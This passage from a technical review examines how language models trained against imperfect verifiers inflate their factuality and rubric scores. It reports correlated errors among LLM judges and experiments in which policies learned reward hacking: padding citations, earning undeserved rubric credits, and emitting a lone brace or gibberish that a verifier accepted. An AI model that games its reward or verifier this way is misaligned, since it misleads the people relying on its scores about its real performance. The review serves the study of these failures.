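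with separately fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Here $\alpha$ sets how steeply the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ how soon it turns. In the first formula it peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The first formula also passed a proper test. Gao and colleagues settled on it with data for $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

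Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later. A larger policy gained less from the training, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same as for a smaller policy. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point acted much like stopping early, and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that point.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the two scores to selection on noise. Among many answers, the one with the highest proxy score is likely to be good but also scored too high by chance, so its gold score is lower than the proxy score suggests. Under their assumptions, this effect can slow the rise of the gold score but never reverse it. They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the policy producing text unlike anything the proxy was trained on, where the old relation between proxy and gold scores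 no longer holds. For a claim verifier, this second cause corresponds to a change in $s$ and $f$.

Inflation can begin long before the policy's true performance peaks. Until then, the policy is still improving, but by less than the proxy score indicates, so an inflated gain does not mean that training has made the model worse.

The exact coefficients shouldn't be applied to factuality training. A proxy reward model scores text using what it has learned, whereas a claim verifier retrieves evidence, and the gold model was also a language model. Gao and colleagues warn that results from their setting may not transfer, partly because the scores of different reward models are strongly correlated. The rise and fall seems more general. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), earlier work also found it in direct optimisation without a separate reward model. FactTune's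 preference training belongs to this family of methods.

### What a related verifier still misses

We can calculate the effect of selection on noise exactly, which makes it useful for judging a second verifier. Suppose an answer has true quality $X$. The training verifier gives it the score $T=X+E$, and a second verifier gives it $V=X+E'$, where $E$ and $E'$ are their errors. Assume that $X$, $E$ and $E'$ are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, that the errors are independent of $X$, and that the two errors have correlation $\rho=0.5$.

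Now generate 16 answers and keep the one with the highest training score. The training score has a variance of 2, and the largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, so the winner's training score averages $1.77\times\sqrt{2}\approx 2.50$. The expected values of the other two quantities follow from how strongly each varies with $T$:

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid T]=\tfrac{1}{2}\,T\approx 1.25,\qquad \mathbb{E}[V\mid T]=\tfrac{1+\rho}{2}\,T\approx 1.87$$

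Half of the improvement in the training score is therefore luck. The second verifier measures an improvement of 1.87, which is still 0.62 too high. Using it removes only half of the inflation because half of the error is common to both verifiers. With $\rho=0$ it would have measured the true improvement of 1.25, and with $\rho=1$ it would have measured 2.50, the same as the training score.

Independence matters more than accuracy here. If the second verifier's errors had four times the variance but were unrelated to the training verifier's, its average would still be 1.25, though estimating that average well would take more answers. A more accurate verifier whose errors correlate with the training verifier's can still give scores that are too high on average, however many answers it scores.

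The least realistic assumption for factual precision is that the verifier's errors are independent of true quality. An answer with no false claims cannot benefit from false accepts, so there are fewer chances for lucky errors as answers improve. The model also selects once from a fixed set of answers, whereas online training selects repeatedly and changes the answers each time. Because the model doesn't account for a rising $f$, its numbers illustrate how shared error survives a change of verifier but shouldn't be used as forecasts.

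### How closely language models' errors agree

The value of 0.5 was chosen for convenience, but researchers have measured how often different models err together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the measurement closest to claim checking. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, which is similar to checking a claim against a passage. The correct label for each item was the one chosen by the majority of 100 human annotators.

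On the main set of 1,000 items the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effectively independent votes,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

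where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ their average error correlation. Nine judges come to about 2.2 votes. By the same formula, a second judge beside the first brings the total only to about 1.4.

Choosing the second judge from another developer helped only a little. Pairs of judges from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average to 0.46.

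These figures do not apply directly to a claim verifier. Kohli drew the items from a collection built to study human disagreement and counted every wrong label as an error. A claim verifier usually treats both "contradicts" and "neither" as unsupported, so some of those errors would not count. Among the items that all nine judges got wrong, about half of the errors were incorrect "contradicts" labels, which cannot cause a false accept. The correlation of false accepts alone could be higher or lower than 0.39.

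In the running example, suppose the second verifier starts with the same error rates as the training verifier, and let $\phi$ be the correlation between their verdicts on false claims. Before training, the second verifier's acceptance rate is exactly $\phi$ higher on false claims that the training verifier accepts than on those it rejects. If training increases the share of false claims that the training verifier accepts and changes nothing else, a rise of 0.20 in the training verifier's $f$ raises the second verifier's $f$ by $0.20\,\phi$.

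| Correlation $\phi$ | Second verifier's $f$ after training | Measured gain when $p$ rises by 0.10 | Measured gain when $p$ does not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

At 0.39, the second verifier measures the true gain of 0.10 almost exactly, but only because two errors happen to cancel. Its imperfect accuracy shrinks the gain, and the shared false accepts make up the difference. When there is no true gain, the false accepts still add four points, so the verifier shows an improvement that does not exist. A small gain under a related verifier is therefore weak evidence of a real one, while a gain of 20 points would be hard to explain by shared false accepts alone. Telling the two columns apart in a real evaluation requires estimating $f$ on the trained model's own answers, which takes human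 labels.

Other measurements suggest that no single correlation fits all pairs of models or all subjects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%, and a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model. The paper attributes this to shared misconceptions, often centred on an attractive wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examined four pairs of models on difficult science questions.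 When at least one model in a pair was wrong, the share of attempts where both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2% to 47%.

### Judges that favour related models

The correlations above are between two judges, but errors that a judge shares with the policy can also distort a score. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong. In factuality training, the judge is often larger than the policy, as in FactGRPO, so it seems more likely to overstate accuracy than to understate it, at least when the retrieved evidence is not enough and the judge relies on memory.

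Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges also favour models outside their own family that make similar mistakes to theirs. They had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, and separately measured how similar each model's mistakes were to the judge's. More similar models received higher marks, even after adjusting for their real accuracy (partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65). In one case the bias reversed a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The judges had no documents to consult, so the result is most relevant to claims on which retrieval finds little.

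Training on a judge's output can create a similar advantage where there was none. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the same small model on answers written by different large models, then had those large models compare the copies. They measured bias by how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of both judges' win rates for that student. The bias was 23.6% when the judge had written the training answers, 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series as the writer, and 2.8% when the judge came from another series in the same family. One pair of judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, showed practically no bias.

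Model family matters much more in this experiment than in Kohli's, probably because the tasks differ. Li, Sun and colleagues asked for overall preferences, which a familiar style can influence, and found the strongest effects on subjective questions. Kohli's judges had to decide what a given text implies. Switching to another developer's model may therefore make a helpfulness score much more reliable but improve the verdicts behind factual precision only a little.

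## How far training scores and stronger judgements drift apart in controlled experiments

In 2025 and 2026, several teams trained models on one verifier's verdicts and had a better verifier score the same answers, to measure how much the training score was inflated. None of the experiments in this section used a claim verifier. The teams trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, solve mathematics problems, or explain the decisions of small access-control programs. In some runs the two scores stayed almost equal, while in others they ended more than a quarter of the scale apart. As in the studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, the gap depended less on how often the training verifier made mistakes than on whether the model could learn to trigger them.

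### Credits that a stronger panel rejects

In rubric-based training, each prompt comes with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. A verifier marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way on medical and science questions. They used either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the training verifier and kept everything else the same. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers with the same rubrics and instructions. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

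Their main measure is the *exploitation rate*. They compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training verifier marks as met now but did not at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

$$E_t=\frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums run over all criteria of all evaluation prompts. $w$ is the criterion's weight, $N_t$ is 1 for a new credit at checkpoint $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $J_t$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects the criterion.

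| Training verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | between 15% and 21%, no upward trend | between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, also started near 39% and climbed about 25 points, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

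The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejects. It excludes everything the verifier had already credited, so it differs from the false-accept rate, and a rate of 65% does not mean that 65% of the reward is false. The rate can also rise without any increase in mistakes. Suppose 100 criteria become newly credited early in training and the panel rejects 39 of them. If a later interval also has 39 bad credits but only 21 good ones, the rate rises from 39% to 65% because the model is making fewer real improvements. Mahmoud and colleagues report that bad credits did become more common in these runs, but the rate alone could not have shown this.

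The panel's own scores are better evidence of what happened to the model. With GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Training too long did little harm, though. The panel's score for the last medical checkpoint was 0.45% to 1.81% lower than for its highest-scoring checkpoint, depending on the size of the policy.

Results followed a similar pattern on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed there. Even training with the weak verifier produced a real gain on this benchmark, but that verifier's score never indicated when to stop training.

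When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the 15–28% of credits that the panel rejected in GPT-OSS-120B's runs may therefore be the panel's own mistakes. GPT-4o-mini scored only four to six points lower than GPT-OSS-120B on this comparison, so a modest difference in accuracy went with a large difference in training. But each combination of subject and verifier had only one training run, so chance could account for some of that large difference.

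A stronger judge also can't correct a fault in the rubric it applies. When the panel of three models used the rubrics, it preferred the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without them it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalized errors.

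### Which flaws did harm when the true score was known

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided the problem of imperfect panels by choosing a task with an exact score. The task uses small access-control programs that allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. The language model must explain a decision by citing the features that determined it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can check them all and list every minimal set of features that settles the decision. The exact score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that belong to at least one such set) and recall (the share of one complete set that the model cited), minus small penalties for excessive length or the wrong decision.

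A model with 4 billion parameters was trained for 150 steps against the exact score, and the training was repeated with seven kinds of flawed verifier. Before training, the model scored 0.731 on programs outside its training set. Where the table gives more than one score for a verifier, each comes from a separate run.

| Training verifier | Exact score after training | The verifier's own score |
|---|---|---|
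| exact | 0.838 and 0.905 | correct |
| recall only, so unnecessary citations cost nothing | 0.692 | much too high |
| checks only whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.667 and 0.639 | much too high |
| checks only whether the stated decision is right | 0.714 | much too high |
| misreads each feature with a probability of 5% | 0.821 | slightly too low |
| misreads each feature with a probability of 15% | 0.678 and 0.648 | too low |
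| misreads each feature with a probability of 30% | 0.641 | too low |
| has a copy of the program with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 | much too low |
| cannot tell some similar features apart | 0.844 and 0.806 | about right |
| uses a language model to find the citations | 0.865 | slightly too high |

After training with the recall-only verifier, the model scored 0.974 on that verifier but only 0.692 on the exact score. Some of this gap may have existed before training, because recall and the exact score measure different things. The fall in the exact score, from 0.731 before training, is clearer evidence of harm. Training on the exact score instead raised it to 0.871 on average. The model trained on recall had learned to pad its explanations, citing an average of 7.4 features, up from 6.1. The sufficiency verifier had the same weakness, since adding features can never make a sufficient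 set insufficient.

Harm to the model and inflation of its score don't always occur together. With misreadings at 15%, the model ended up about as bad as with the recall-only verifier, but the verifier's score was too low, so relying on it would not have led anyone to report a false gain. With the verifier that was missing a rule, the model's score was more than 0.3 too low, but training worked about as well as it did with the exact score.

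Because training compares answers within a group, a verifier that gives every answer too low a score does little harm as long as it still puts them in the right order. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measured each verifier's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. It was 0.21 for the sufficiency verifier, 0.13 for recall only, and just 0.02 to 0.04 for the two missing-rule verifiers whose selection errors they highlight. They then fitted

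$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u$$

Here damage is how much lower the model's final exact score is than that of a model trained on the exact score, $s$ is the selection error, and $u$ is the share of training steps from which the model learns anything. $\beta$ was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate answers and 0.77 for those that underrate them, so overrating did about 2.3 times as much damage for the same selection error. The verifier that checked only the decision had a selection error of about 0.5, no better than chance, but it did limited damage because $u$ was small. Almost every answer contained the right decision and received full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

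The team repeated the experiment with different software and hardware, and in some runs a different model. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten repeat runs, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. But the damage was smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. Five planned attempts to explain the difference failed. Overrating again did more damage than underrating, but the estimate of how much more was very uncertain. The coefficients aren't a reliable guide to the damage in another setting, and all these results come from one narrow kind of task.

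### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Selection error worked as a warning in that experiment because the researchers could test each verifier on padded explanations in advance. An ordinary accuracy test may contain none of the answers that a policy later learns to write. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of this in mathematics, where a verifier only has to decide whether a final answer matches a known correct one. In their setup, a rule-based program compares the two answers, and a small language model rechecks any answer the program rejects.

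Fine-tuning the small model as a verifier raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on a fixed collection of answers that the program had not marked correct. The fine-tuned verifier was then used to train Qwen2.5-7B, and GPT-4o marked a sample of 1,000 answers at each checkpoint. The training reward and GPT-4o's score stayed close until about step 450. The reward then rose sharply, and GPT-4o's score fell steeply towards the end. The policy had learned to produce answers that the verifier wrongly accepted, such as a single opening brace or a long stretch of meaningless text.

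The original verifier was less accurate than the fine-tuned one but trained the policy better. At their best checkpoints, the policies averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with the original verifier, 55.6% with the fine-tuned one, and 55.0% with the rule-based program alone. These scores don't reflect the later collapse.

The original verifier was still vulnerable, however. When the researchers submitted empty symbols as answers, it accepted 23.6% of them. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was not capable enough to find this weakness. If so, a stronger policy might have found it.

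The scores from another verifier, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues recommend this design because it gives the policy no intermediate reasoning to manipulate. But this verifier was also larger and more accurate than the fine-tuned one, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

Whether a policy finds an exploit also depends on chance and on how long training lasts. In one experiment covered by Gupta and Joshi, a judge with a known weakness led to collapse in five of ten otherwise identical runs. In another, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. The policy learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but not the other two. A single run without a visible gap is therefore weak evidence that policies won't learn to exploit the verifier.

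### Does training tolerate a cheap verifier?

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these warnings. The researchers used rubrics to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench, and the largest also on financial and legal questions. Twelve models served as training verifiers, though not all of them in every setting. The researchers evaluated the trained policies on held-out tasks by averaging scores from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Before training, they measured how well each verifier's verdicts on a fixed set of answers agreed with those of the same three judges.

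These are some of the results for the 8-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench's hard questions. Agreement is an F1 score, where 1 would be perfect.

| Training verifier | Agreement with the three judges | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| none (untrained model) | | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
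| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |

A verifier's agreement with the judges poorly predicted how well it would train a policy. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B agreed equally well with the judges, but training with one doubled the policy's score and training with the other halved it, for reasons that remain unclear. Plesner and colleagues emphasize that a cheap verifier can train a model as well as an expensive one. Gemma 4 26B cost about $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6, and its policies scored on average one point below the best in each comparison. But they picked Gemma after seeing the results, so a team that had to choose a verifier in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

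Whether a verifier is good enough also depends on the policy and the questions. On the mix of hard and ordinary HealthBench questions, the smallest model scored 0.29 before training. Its score was lower after training with seven of the eleven verifiers. With LFM2 24B as the verifier, its score fell to 0.03 and its answers shrank to about one token.

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when we compare what each study measured.

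| Study | Task | Length of training | Better judgement | Compared it with the training score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | medical and science rubrics | up to 475 steps | panel of three models | yes |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | explaining access decisions | 150 steps | exact calculation | yes |
| Huang and colleagues | mathematics | more than 450 steps | GPT-4o | yes |
| Plesner and colleagues | medical, financial and legal rubrics | about 100 steps, or 50 for finance and law | average of three models | no |

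The last column is the most important for circular evaluation. Plesner and colleagues asked which verifier produces the best policy, not how far that verifier overrates the policy it has trained. A verifier can be good enough for training and still be too unreliable to measure the result. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, training with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier improved the policy's HealthBench score, but GPT-4o-mini also gave the policy more and more undeserved credit. Plesner and colleagues did not report the cheap verifiers' scores as their results.

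Training length probably explains some of the remaining difference. Mahmoud and colleagues used about 130 prompts per step and Plesner and colleagues 120, so their steps are roughly comparable. Mahmoud and colleagues' policy trained with GPT-4o-mini was still improving on HealthBench at step 100 and began to decline only after step 200, so they would have seen no decline if they had stopped where Plesner and colleagues did. Plesner and colleagues say that their results may not hold for longer training and that they did not test specifically for reward hacking. They noticed that answers to the financial and legal questions grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to almost the limit of 5,000, but could not tell whether the extra text was useful.

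The kind of verifier also matters. In the experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, the verifiers that inflated scores most left out part of what they were supposed to measure, so the policy could reliably raise its score by padding. Training went well when a language model did the checking and still had to penalize unnecessary citations. This agrees with the better results of Plesner and colleagues. Their data do not show that a verifier's ability to rank answers explains the remaining differences. On the mixed HealthBench questions, GPT-OSS-20B had the highest rank correlation with the three judges, 0.87, but the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with it had the third-lowest score of the twelve.

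Plesner and colleagues' experiments support using a cheap verifier for a short training run, provided that a stronger judge checks the result. They do not show that the cheap verifier's score can be trusted. They also could not have detected a fault in the rubrics, because all three judges applied the same ones.

### What carries over to claim verifiers

Most of the exploits Huang and colleagues found would fail against a claim verifier. A brace or a page of gibberish contains no claims, so the judge has nothing to accept. Claim extraction probably also removes some stylistic tricks, because the judge reads a short restatement of each claim instead of the policy's prose. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when the answers were rephrased. I expect a smaller loss with a claim verifier, because extraction already does much of the rephrasing.

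The mistakes in the rubric experiment are more likely to transfer. Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 undeserved credits by cause, and three kinds of mistake occurred about equally often:

- In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. A claim verifier would make this mistake if it accepted "she won the award in 2015" from a passage that mentions the award but not the year.
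- In 35%, the verifier filled in something that the answer did not state. The equivalent for claims is a judge that relies on its memory when the retrieved passage is silent.
- In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point, much as a passage can be about the right person without supporting the claim.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of causes was nearly the same. If this also holds for claim verifiers, a stronger judge would make fewer such mistakes but still make all three kinds. Splitting answers into very small claims should reduce the first kind, since a claim with one part cannot be half true, but it won't help when the judge accepts a passage that is merely on topic.

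Some errors in a claim verifier are probably harmless for training. A verifier that relies on an old copy of Wikipedia rejects recent facts in every answer. Like the access-control program with a missing rule, it lowers all the scores without changing their order much, unless some answers contain more recent facts than others. With an all-or-nothing reward like that of Binary RAR, the policy learns nothing from a prompt if all the answers pass or all of them fail, just as it learned little from the verifier that checked only the decision. This wastes training time but does not teach the policy to write falsehoods that the verifier accepts.

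The percentages do not carry over to factuality training, and the exploitation rate needs a new definition because a policy can make different claims each time it answers, while a rubric's criteria stay the same at every checkpoint. A workable substitute is the share of the increase in accepted claims after training that is false. In the earlier example where true precision rises to 0.60 and the false-accept rate doubles, the verifier accepts 15 more claims per 100 after training, and six of those 15 are false, which gives a rate of 40%.

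FactGRPO comes closest to a real test with claims, but its two verifiers have too much in common for either to provide the independent labels this calculation needs. People would have to produce those labels by checking a sample of accepted claims from before and after training.

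## Rescoring factuality-trained models with other verifiers and other evidence

Human labels are expensive, so researchers more often rescore trained models with a different judge or different evidence. If a gain comes from falsehoods that the original verifier wrongly accepts, it should shrink when the verifier changes. Amatya and colleagues retrained five factuality methods on one base model, scored them all the same way, and found almost none of the published improvement. The details of the experiment mostly point to causes other than circularity, although the result looks like evidence of it.

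### Five methods on one base model

Two of the five methods, FLAME and FactAlign, learn offline from scored answers. The other three, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH, use online reinforcement learning. FAITH also estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question, writes that estimate into the prompt, and gives a reward that depends on it.

All five started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and went through their own training stages, with the original papers' data and settings as far as Amatya and colleagues could recover them. The alignment stages trained LoRA adapters, which add a small number of weights and leave the original weights fixed. The models then answered 495 biography prompts and 253 fact-seeking instructions from the Alpaca-Fact set. VeriScore scored the answers using web search.

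| Model | Claims per biography | Supported claims per biography | Precision on biographies | Precision on Alpaca-Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1%* | 58.2% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 10.1%* |

An asterisk marks a significant difference from the untrained model. Precision is an average over answers, so it doesn't equal the ratio of the two claim counts. An answer with no claims counts as zero, which explains FAITH's low score on Alpaca-Fact. FAITH's biographies are about three words long, so its 37.4% isn't a meaningful improvement.

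Two gains were significant when a language model also removed supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt: FAITH's precision on its very short biographies, and FactGRPO's F1@20 on biographies, which was 34.2% compared with 32.5% for the untrained model. The FactGRPO gain was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues raised $K$ from 20 to 23. Still, a test that can detect a 1.7-point difference would have detected a 20-point gain.

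None of the trained models improved significantly on short questions either. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the untrained model answered 41.6% correctly, FactGRPO 23.1% and FAITH 17.0%. The other three trained models scored within two points of the untrained model.

### Why the missing gains don't show circularity

The common benchmark isn't an independent test of FactGRPO, because FactGRPO's reward imitates VeriScore. If the published gain had come from exploiting VeriScore, a faithful retraining should have produced the same inflated gain on this benchmark. The gain disappeared even though most of the overlap between the reward and the benchmark remained, so removing the overlap can't explain the difference.

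A more likely explanation is that the model had too little training. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning, about 11% of the published number, and trained an adapter instead of fine-tuning the full model. In their first run, the average reward over successive blocks of 80 steps was 0.704, 0.704, 0.686, 0.741 and 0.718. A policy whose reward hardly changes has learned little, including how to exploit the verifier. They therefore describe the run as a test of a tenth of the training budget, not of the method.

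The shortage of reinforcement learning steps doesn't explain everything. In the original work, fine-tuning on 3,000 selected examples raised average precision by about 11 points before reinforcement learning began. Amatya and colleagues fine-tuned on the same examples, but precision was then practically the same as the untrained model's, at 35.3% on biographies and 61.6% on Alpaca-Fact. The comparison is rough because the original average covers six benchmarks, but something else must have differed, perhaps in the fine-tuning or in how each team ran VeriScore.

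Published gains also shrank when retrained models were scored with the original metric. Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME at its original size of 70 billion parameters and scored it with FActScore. Its advantage over a standard training pipeline on biographies was 2.6 points, compared with the published 5.6. The two training runs were not identical, because the original reward models were unreleased and Amatya and colleagues had to substitute others.

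The difference was larger for FactAlign. The paper reports that the small model gemma-2b gained 24.8 points in F1@100, while the retrained version lost 2.6 points. Both results used SAFE as the metric. The retraining left out a set of general-domain preference data, and in the original paper, a version trained without that data also got worse, by 0.4 points. The missing data is therefore a better explanation than circularity.

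The common benchmark has other weaknesses. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs. FLAME is supposed to learn from the policy's own answers, but in this benchmark its supervised stage reused text from the older Llama-2-70B. Failure to reproduce a gain under these conditions is a reason to doubt that the method works easily in other setups, but it is weak evidence about whether the original model became more truthful.

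### Every method's answers under every reward

Amatya and colleagues also tested more directly whether the models had learned to exploit their own rewards, by scoring each method's answers with every method's reward. The first row gives the untrained model's score, and the other rows give differences from it. The rewards use different scales, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Answers from | FLAME's reward | FactAlign's reward | KnowRL's reward | FactGRPO's reward | FAITH's reward |
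|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained model | 1.13 | −1.15 | −0.392 | −1.000 | 3.85 |
| FLAME | −0.09* | −0.25* | +0.050* | 0.000 | +2.16 |
| FactAlign | −0.01 | +0.05* | +0.026 | 0.000 | +0.03 |
| KnowRL | −0.12* | +0.03 | +0.004 | 0.000 | −0.32 |
| FactGRPO | −0.40* | −2.24* | −0.349* | +1.028* | −3.97 |

FAITH's answers are missing because the rewards per word are not comparable for answers of only one word.

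A model that had learned to exploit its own reward should score well under that reward and less well under the others. Only FactAlign and FactGRPO scored highest under their own rewards, and FactAlign's lead was small. Under FLAME's own reward, FLAME's answers scored significantly lower than the untrained model's. Under KnowRL's, the trained and untrained models scored almost the same. A circular evaluation would therefore have shown no gain from training for either FLAME or KnowRL.

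FactGRPO's large lead under its own reward comes from a format check, not from factual accuracy. The reward gives −1 to any answer that lacks the required layout of reasoning followed by a marked answer. Every answer from the other models failed this check and scored exactly −1. FactGRPO's answers averaged only about 0.03, partly because 17% of its biographies and 40% of its Alpaca-Fact answers also broke the layout. Comparing the answers' factual content would require removing the format check first.

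Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards credit length, format or brevity instead of the factuality that the benchmarks measure. The disagreement between columns partly supports this. For example, FLAME's answers scored above the untrained model's under the rewards of KnowRL and FAITH, although FLAME had no significant advantage on any benchmark.

The length adjustment makes the table hard to interpret. The table gives the rewards of FLAME, FactAlign and FAITH per thousand words. If a reward is factual precision, a 300-word answer with a precision of 0.35 scores 1.17 per thousand words, while a 400-word answer with a precision of 0.40 scores only 1.00, even though it is more accurate. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from this adjustment and not from the rewards themselves.

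### Replacing web search with Wikipedia

Amatya and colleagues tested how much the evidence matters by having the same judge score the same claims from the same biographies, using passages from the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. The untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, and its supported claims fell from 12.0 to 5.5 per biography.

The lower figure is not a better estimate of the truth. Web results supported nearly every claim that Wikipedia supported, but the Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web results supported. Many of the remaining claims may be true details that the article omits. In the earlier formula, using Wikipedia passages instead of web results lowers the true-accept rate and may also lower the false-accept rate.

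The ranking also changed. With web search, FactGRPO and FLAME had slightly lower precision than the untrained model. With Wikipedia, both had higher precision, though only FactGRPO's lead was significant. KnowRL remained significantly below the untrained model.

FactGRPO's score fell less than the untrained model's when the evidence changed from web search to the stricter Wikipedia check. If training had simply inflated the score, it should have fallen more. The reward used web search, so any falsehoods the model had learned to get past that evidence should have raised its web score and then lost their support under the Wikipedia check.

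The evidence is limited, because this FactGRPO model had barely trained and had little opportunity to learn exploits. The judge also stayed the same, so a phrasing that misled it about web results could also mislead it about Wikipedia passages. A better score under Wikipedia doesn't prove that the model had become more truthful, either. It wrote slightly fewer claims than the untrained model, and if it mostly dropped minor details that the article doesn't mention, the share of its true claims supported by Wikipedia would rise.

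FLAME was designed around FActScore, which normally checks biographies against Wikipedia, so the swap probably brought the evaluation closer to FLAME's training evidence. Its move up the ranking is therefore what we would expect from circularity. The lead wasn't significant, so it is weak evidence either way, but it shows why a change of evidence has to be judged separately for each method.

The results for FactAlign's released checkpoint are more informative because they concern the model its developers trained. Amatya and colleagues compared this checkpoint with its base model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 190 prompts. With SAFE and web search, F1@100 rose from 41.5% to 44.1%, a gain of 2.68 points. The number of claims per answer stayed near 46, while unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 and supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4. When the evidence came from a December 2021 copy of Wikipedia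 instead, the gain was 3.13 points.

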